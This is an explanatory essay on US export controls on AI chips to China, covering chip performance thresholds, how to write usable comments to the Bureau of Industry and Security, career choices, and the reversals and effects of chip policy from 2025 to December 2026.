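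Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the second tier. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives it 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 2,368. Because that score is above 1,600, the H20 also needed a density below 3.2, and so an area of more than 740 mm² (2,368 / 3.2). A large chip with much of its circuitry switched off can meet both conditions, because the rule counts the whole area, including the parts that are switched off. Wccftech reports that the H20 has 78 of the full design's 144 processor blocks.

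| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | Computing score | Link to other chips | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | License | License |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No license | License |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No license | No license |

A generalist who knew only that the United States restricted powerful chips would have missed nearly all of this, and even exporters struggled. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) held its public briefing six days after announcing the first rule, it had already received more than 100 written questions.

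Some of the documents are misleading or contain errors. Nvidia's data sheet for a workstation version of the A800 lists 623.8 trillion operations per second, but that figure apparently assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero, and BIS doesn't count the speedup. Lenovo's guide lists up to 2,039 GB/s of memory bandwidth for the A800, more than three times the 2022 communication limit, but that limit excluded traffic between a processor and its memory. In 2023 BIS told a commenter that it "retains" the communication limit, yet the new text of entry 3A090 leaves it out, and exporters have to follow the entry. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) misprints one density limit as 2.92 instead of 5.92. A reader who relied on it would think that a chip with a score of 2,500 and a density of 3 was outside the rule. BIS also made mistakes,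 and corrected some of them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

The 2023 test's main weakness was technical, and even perfect knowledge of the rule's text would not have revealed it. Training a model depends heavily on computing speed, but a chip generating text spends much of its time reading the model from memory. The test put no limit on memory speed, so its computing score was a poor guide to how fast a chip could generate text. The H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, about twice as fast as the best version of the A100. The semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models.

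Industrial knowledge helps predict how companies will respond. BIS took a year to close the gap in its rules that the A800 used. When SemiAnalysis described the H20 and two related chips, Nvidia already had samples and was about to mass-produce them. Knowledge of manufacturing also explains why Chinese factories could not easily replace the A100. In Rhodium Group's rough example, a silicon wafer holds about 600 phone chips or 66 chips the size of an A100. Twenty random defects leave 97 percent of the phone chips working but only 70 percent of the large ones.

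Other choices are political and can't be settled by calculation. The US and Dutch governments used the same measure of precision for lithography machines, but the Dutch controlled machines accurate to 1.5 nanometers or better, while the United States also controlled less precise ones, up to 2.4 nanometers. Rhodium attributes the difference to how far each government was willing to go to slow China's chipmakers. Policy on the H20 chip later changed more than once without any change to the chip.

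### From knowledge to a request

One practitioner has suggested a five-step way to build this kind of expertise almost from scratch:

1. List five to ten people who know the topic and talk to them, leaving the busiest and most intimidating until last.
2. Note what is confusing and which ideas keep coming up, and choose a first project from these notes.
3. Write down what a particular person or agency should do, in as much detail as possible, and how it could go wrong.
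4. Treat the proposal as a hypothesis. Decide what evidence would refute it, look for that evidence, and revise or drop the proposal.
5. Publish something, even if it only explains why the topic is a dead end.

The practitioner followed only a looser version of these steps, so they are sensible advice but not a tested method. The interviews are probably easier than newcomers fear. One person asked a think-tank expert an obscure question about the Federal Reserve, and the expert didn't know the answer but spent a surprising amount of time helping to find it.

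The third step is where most vague ideas fail. Suppose that in late 2023 someone wanted to tell the government to "stop Nvidia from designing around the chip rules". No official could do much with that. BIS was accepting comments on its new rule until December 18, and a usable version might have read:

> BIS should add a paragraph to entry 3A090 covering chips that are designed or marketed for data centers and have a total processing performance of 1,600 or more and a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second or more. Exports of these chips to China should require a license, with a presumption of denial. BIS should use the highest memory bandwidth in the manufacturer's published specifications, as it already does for computing speed.

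This proposal names the office, the entry, the thresholds and the license policy. It would have covered the H20 but not gaming chips, which companies don't market for data centers. It is also specific enough for other people to criticize. An engineer might object that Nvidia would sell a chip with 1.9 terabytes per second. An industry analyst might show that Chinese firms could soon supply something as good, in which case the author should change the proposal or abandon it.

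The public comments on the 2022 rule give some evidence that precision helps. BIS received 43 comments covering 78 topics. One commenter noticed that an entry on computer technology carried a national security control that BIS had probably not intended, and BIS removed the control. Others complained that the rule never defined "operations", and BIS worked with a technical advisory committee to write a clearer formula. By contrast, a commenter who asked for closer ties with China got a general statement of US policy.

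But BIS also rejected some precise requests. One commenter asked it to exempt computers with a single restricted chip, and BIS refused because buyers could use such computers to get around the rule. Most of the successful comments helped BIS do what it already wanted, which is much easier than changing its goals.

### Where to work, and how long it takes

A think tank offers time for research and the freedom to publish. 80,000 Hours thinks one substantial, widely read analysis can quickly establish someone as credible, even without a long CV. But think-tank researchers usually can't see how BIS handles individual sales, because the law generally requires the agency to keep license applications confidential.

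Agency staff can see those applications and may get to draft the rule. But they have less say over what they work on, and the direction may come from above, as when the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the remote-access rule of November 2026.

A congressional office is a poor place to work out a chip threshold, since its staff cover many subjects and Congress doesn't vote on BIS rules. It is better suited to drafting a law or pressing an agency for answers, and detail helps with both. When one member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad, BIS replied that it wanted its controls to be as focused as possible and cited as an example a change that other commenters had requested in detail.

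Someone who already has a lever in mind will therefore usually do better at a think tank or an agency. One practitioner advises people who are still choosing to take any related policy job early, because in their experience getting hired has little to do with knowing a specific topic. TechCongress advises newcomers to start writing at once, since even rough memos speed up learning.

The 2023 advice to newcomers gives a figure of six months, which is plausible for a first contribution, such as a short paper on why the chip test should include memory speed. That might mean a month of reading and interviews, two months of drafting, two of testing the proposal and one of preparing it for publication. 80,000 Hours is describing a higher level of skill when it says the hardware expertise that governance most needs takes "some years of studying or working with hardware". The threshold calculation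 takes an afternoon, but learning which specification matters for which kind of work, or which one a chip designer could change cheaply, takes much longer. People with technical training start ahead, and even a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington.

The government's timetable is less flexible. BIS first gave the public 60 days to comment on the 2022 rule and later extended the deadline to January 31, 2023. That still left less than four months, too short for most newcomers to learn the subject. BIS published its changes a year after the rule came out. Other questions stay open longer. In October 2023, BIS asked cloud companies and others how it should deal with Chinese firms that used restricted chips in data centers abroad, and it issued its rule on remote access in November 2026. Someone who began learning the topic when BIS first asked would have had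 three years to prepare.

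## What can go wrong: chip controls from 2025 to December 2026

Someone who had mastered US chip controls by the end of 2024 saw the policy change course repeatedly over the next two years. Some changes made that knowledge more valuable, while others made large parts of it useless.

### Five turns in two years

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and it would have controlled the weights of some AI models. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Anyone who had spent the spring learning the tiers had wasted most of that effort. But as Morrison Foerster explains, BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime companies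 could not tell whether the parts that restated older guidance still applied. That uncertainty made people who knew the older rules more useful.

The government reversed course faster on Nvidia's H20 chip. The Commerce Department began requiring a license to export it in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Experts who had warned about the H20's fast memory were useful in April, but the July decision had little to do with memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China to restart shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets. Phenomenal World (2025) describes how angry the decision made Washington's national security experts. Legal knowledge didn't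 help them either. US law forbids charging a fee for an export license application, so a specialist could see the problem with the 15 percent payment, but the government and the companies made the deal anyway.

On December 8, 2025, the administration announced that it would also allow sales of the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20. BIS carried this out on January 13, 2026, by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026) describes the conditions. Exports to China may not exceed half of comparable shipments to US customers, sellers must identify the final users, and the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff. The tariff looks like a way to collect money without charging for a license. Someone had to design these terms even though experts had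 lost the argument over whether to sell.

In the same month, the House voted 369 to 22 on remote access, which made people who understood both data centers and the 2018 law that gives BIS its powers more valuable. Tang and Tran's working group thought limits on data centers abroad were "quite doable", because the government could attach them to the export of the chips. Limits on data centers inside the United States were legally harder.

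BIS took the easier route in November 2026. Its new rule requires a license to supply AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the exporter knows that the center will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, the computing score BIS has used since 2023. That is about 2,400 A100 chips at 4,992 points each. Expertise was more useful here than in the other four turns, because a specialist could do this calculation on the first day and start drafting a comment on whether the threshold was right.

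Even so, expertise did not determine the timing. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in a scandal involving a business associate. The associate's company, Megaspeed, had bought Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The rule also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Huang had returned to the job by December 3, when he testified to the Senate. Touchberry (2026) reports in *Rubio, Bessent, Nvidia board in crosshairs after Huang testimony* that senators next want to hear from the secretaries of state and the treasury, neither of whom runs BIS.

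Congress may soon write some of the limits into law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the move in July to put three chip measures into the annual defense bill. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If they pass, specialists who know only how BIS makes rules will have to learn how Congress writes and amends laws.

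### Officials may trade the lever away

The H20 reversal shows that a specialist can win the technical argument and still lose the policy decision because of a trade negotiation over magnets. That risk continued into 2026. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on export controls when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026. One early sign of trouble is a change in license policy when neither the chip nor its uses have changed. Another is trade negotiators starting to announce the licensing decisions.

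Bargaining can be a legitimate use of export controls. If the United States needed rare earths more than it needed to keep H20s out of China, the exchange may have been right, and someone who knows only chips is badly placed to judge that. Diplomacy also doesn't always weaken the controls. BIS announced the November rule the same week Trump was due to visit China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

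Experts can avoid this by preparing for looser controls as carefully as for tighter ones. Officials had five weeks between the H200 announcement and the rule. An expert who had only worked on a ban had little to offer them, but one who had thought about license conditions could have told them which ones the government would be able to check. The government can verify the cap on shipments from sales records, but Tang and Tran think it will be very hard to verify who uses the chips once they are in China.

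### The controls may not work

A control can fail because the restricted chips reach China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. That would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's capacity would be smuggled.

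Epoch reached this figure using two methods. Indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legal channels suggested about 530,000, and reporting on sellers inside China suggested about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both estimates depend on guesses about how much went undetected. For the first, Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 percent. More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. This total is hard to compare with Epoch's because it is measured in electrical power and based partly on private data, but it doesn't suggest that the problem is small.

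China could also make up the loss with its own chips. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. But Chinese chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so counting chips overstates China's progress. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the computing capacity of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which the controls restrict. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

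The controls on chipmaking equipment also seem to have raised costs. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* cites estimates that China's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC and yields about a third as many working chips. But ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, which calls the 2022 rule "excellent", concedes that the controls were not slowing China's progress in advanced chipmaking as intended.

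The evidence on AI models is more mixed. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average and never less than four. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concludes that the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7 percent. The two findings are partly compatible, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up, but they can't both be right about who has held the lead. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* adds that the Chinese company Zhipu built a model with similar coding ability using only Chinese chips.

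There is good evidence that controls limit China's computing capacity, but much weaker evidence that they hold back its models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth, partly because it counts chips that Chinese firms use remotely. Nobody can observe how many chips those firms would have bought without the controls, and better algorithms can make up for some of the shortage.

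License policy may matter more in the short run than anything Huawei does. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so a million of them would provide more computing power than all the chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. Whether they arrive depends partly on Beijing, which has approved imports selectively. According to reports that Tang and Tran cite, it has also sometimes required firms to buy Chinese chips as well.

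A specialist can guard against wishful thinking by writing down, before the next estimate appears, which results would count as failure. One such result would be Chinese models catching up while Chinese computing capacity stays far behind, which would suggest that chips were not the main constraint. Another would be smuggled chips outnumbering the ones China buys legally or makes itself. Enforcement would then be the first thing to fix, and it takes different skills from setting thresholds.

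### The goal may be unclear

Helen Toner of CSET argues that the controls lack a clear goal, and officials' statements support this. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo insisted that the 2022 rule was "laser-focused" on China's military. The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* reports that she later said the aim was to stop China from developing frontier AI models at all, which added to years of confusion in the industry. By 2025 Lutnick was describing chip sales as part of a deal for minerals. Tang and Tran could not tell whether the government wanted to cap China's capability, slow its progress or shape the conditions under which it develops.

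These goals call for different rules. A cap has to limit the total number of chips China has, including old ones, while a policy of slowing China down can allow sales of chips a generation behind. A policy of keeping Chinese firms dependent on American technology would encourage some sales. If supporters of the same rule can't agree on what counts as success, the specialist is working on a policy without a settled purpose.

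Vagueness about a rule's purpose can help departments that disagree about China agree on a threshold. They might never have all approved a rule with one narrow purpose. But a specialist can propose a specific, measurable goal, such as keeping China's share of world computing capacity below a stated level. Readers who want something else will then know why they disagree.

### The controls may do harm

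CSET researchers Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise were among the doubters. In *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), they and the scholar Charles Kupchan warned that the controls may spur China's chip industry, reduce American leverage and raise tensions. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* likewise describes an all-out Chinese effort, in response to the controls, to develop chips and end dependence on foreign suppliers.

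The usual reply is that China wanted its own chip industry anyway, and events in 2026 give this some support. If the controls were the main cause of China's drive for self-reliance, allowing H200 sales should have weakened it, but Tang and Tran found no sign that it had. This is only a partial answer, because Chinese officials have seen Washington ban and unban the same chip within four months, so they have good reason not to rely on American supply, whatever the current policy. The reversals may have encouraged self-reliance more than a steady policy in either direction would have.

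The effect on US-China rivalry is harder to measure and may matter more. China answered the restrictions of 2025 by cutting off rare earths, and in July 2026 it denounced the chip measures in the defense bill. People who work on AI risk may want the two governments to agree on limits for dangerous systems, and each round of restrictions and retaliation could make that harder. Supporters of the controls can answer that China has more reason to negotiate if it is behind. Neither claim has much evidence yet. It is sensible to estimate the costs in the same document as the benefits, and to ask someone who studies Chinese policy to check them.

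### The expert may become attached or dependent

People who helped create a policy often end up assessing it. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls at the National Security Council, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that they should remain. McGuire may well be right, and Epoch's figures on Huawei support the same conclusion. But experts who have built their careers on a policy have a reason to treat every failure as an argument for more of it. They can take smuggling as evidence that enforcement is too weak, and China's progress as evidence that the rules came too late. Each explanation is plausible, so the warning sign is that an expert can no longer describe a result that would count against the policy.

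Dohmen and Feldgoise show that an institution can tolerate dissent about its best-known work. An individual can get some of the same protection by asking a colleague who opposes the controls to review drafts, or by working on a second lever, such as model evaluations, so that they have less to lose by admitting that chip controls have failed.

Dependence on one party is a smaller problem for chip controls than for most levers. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted only four months after a change of administration, but chip controls survived. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes growing support from both parties after the Nvidia scandal. Still, an expert whose contacts all served under Biden had few people to call in 2025. Experts can avoid this problem by making contacts in both parties and among career officials who stay when administrations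 change.

Dependence on a funder is more serious in this field because so much of the money comes from one source. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technical experts in government. Critics feared that this network would shift Congress's attention from present harms to distant catastrophes, and they pointed to the funder's ties to leading AI companies.

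Both organizations denied using the fellows to push an agenda. Congressional offices also choose whom to take on, and they often lack the money to hire technical experts themselves. This addresses the charge of secret control better than the concern about selection, because a funder can leave every researcher free and still shape a debate by choosing which subjects to fund. Researchers may be too dependent on a funder if they have no idea who would pay for the same work if the funder lost interest, or if they are reluctant to publish a conclusion the funder would dislike. Disclosing the funding helps readers, but only a second source of income or a job in another sector makes the researcher less dependent.

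### How specialists moved on

The people in the CSET example went on to work on more than one rule. Saif Khan is now at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. On December 7, 2025, IFP published his report on selling H200s to China, one day before the administration announced that it would allow the sales. Few experts have work ready so close to a decision, though the report was probably too late to affect this one. Two months earlier, Khan had published a plan for securing America's supply of rare earths, which applied the method of the CSET papers to a chokepoint where China has the advantage.

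Jason Matheny became president of RAND, a large policy research organization, in 2022. His experience building a research institute that officials trust was useful for that job, which didn't require knowledge of lithography. Tarun Chhabra went to Anthropic, an AI company, to work on national security policy, where experience getting several departments to agree is valuable even when the subject isn't chips. His move also creates a new version of the funder problem, since an AI company has a commercial interest in what its competitors can buy.

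Knowledge of thresholds and license conditions went out of date fastest, sometimes within months. Knowledge of how BIS works, the ability to trace a supply chain, and the trust of former colleagues stayed useful longer. These three people make specializing look safer than it is, because all of them were senior and former White House officials rarely struggle to find work. A junior analyst who knew only the Diffusion Rule's country tiers would have had less to carry over. It is safest to learn the longer-lasting skills while working on the details of current rules.

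### When to leave a lever

A specialist can check once a year whether to continue, using five questions:

1. Is there a decision in the next year or two that the work could affect, and is it clear who will make it?
2. Has anyone involved in such decisions used the work, or asked for help, in the past year?
3. Does the evidence still pass the test that the specialist wrote down in advance?
4. Would the specialist publish the opposite conclusion if the evidence supported it?
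5. Is this still a better use of the next year than the best alternative the specialist could realistically move to?

A "no" to the first question is a reason to switch, unless the decision recurs. A "no" to the second may only mean that a newcomer needs more time, but after two or three years it suggests that the work isn't reaching anyone. A "no" to the third is a reason to change the proposal first, and to leave if no better version can be found. A "no" to the fourth is a reason to look for a new employer or funder before a new subject. The answer to the fifth can justify leaving even a lever that works well, if enough other people now understand it.

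In December 2026, chip controls easily pass the first question, because the remote-access rule is open for comment and chip bills are close to entering the defense bill. The answer to the third depends on what the specialist wanted. One who hoped to limit China's computing capacity has reason to continue, but one who expected Chinese models to fall years behind should reconsider.
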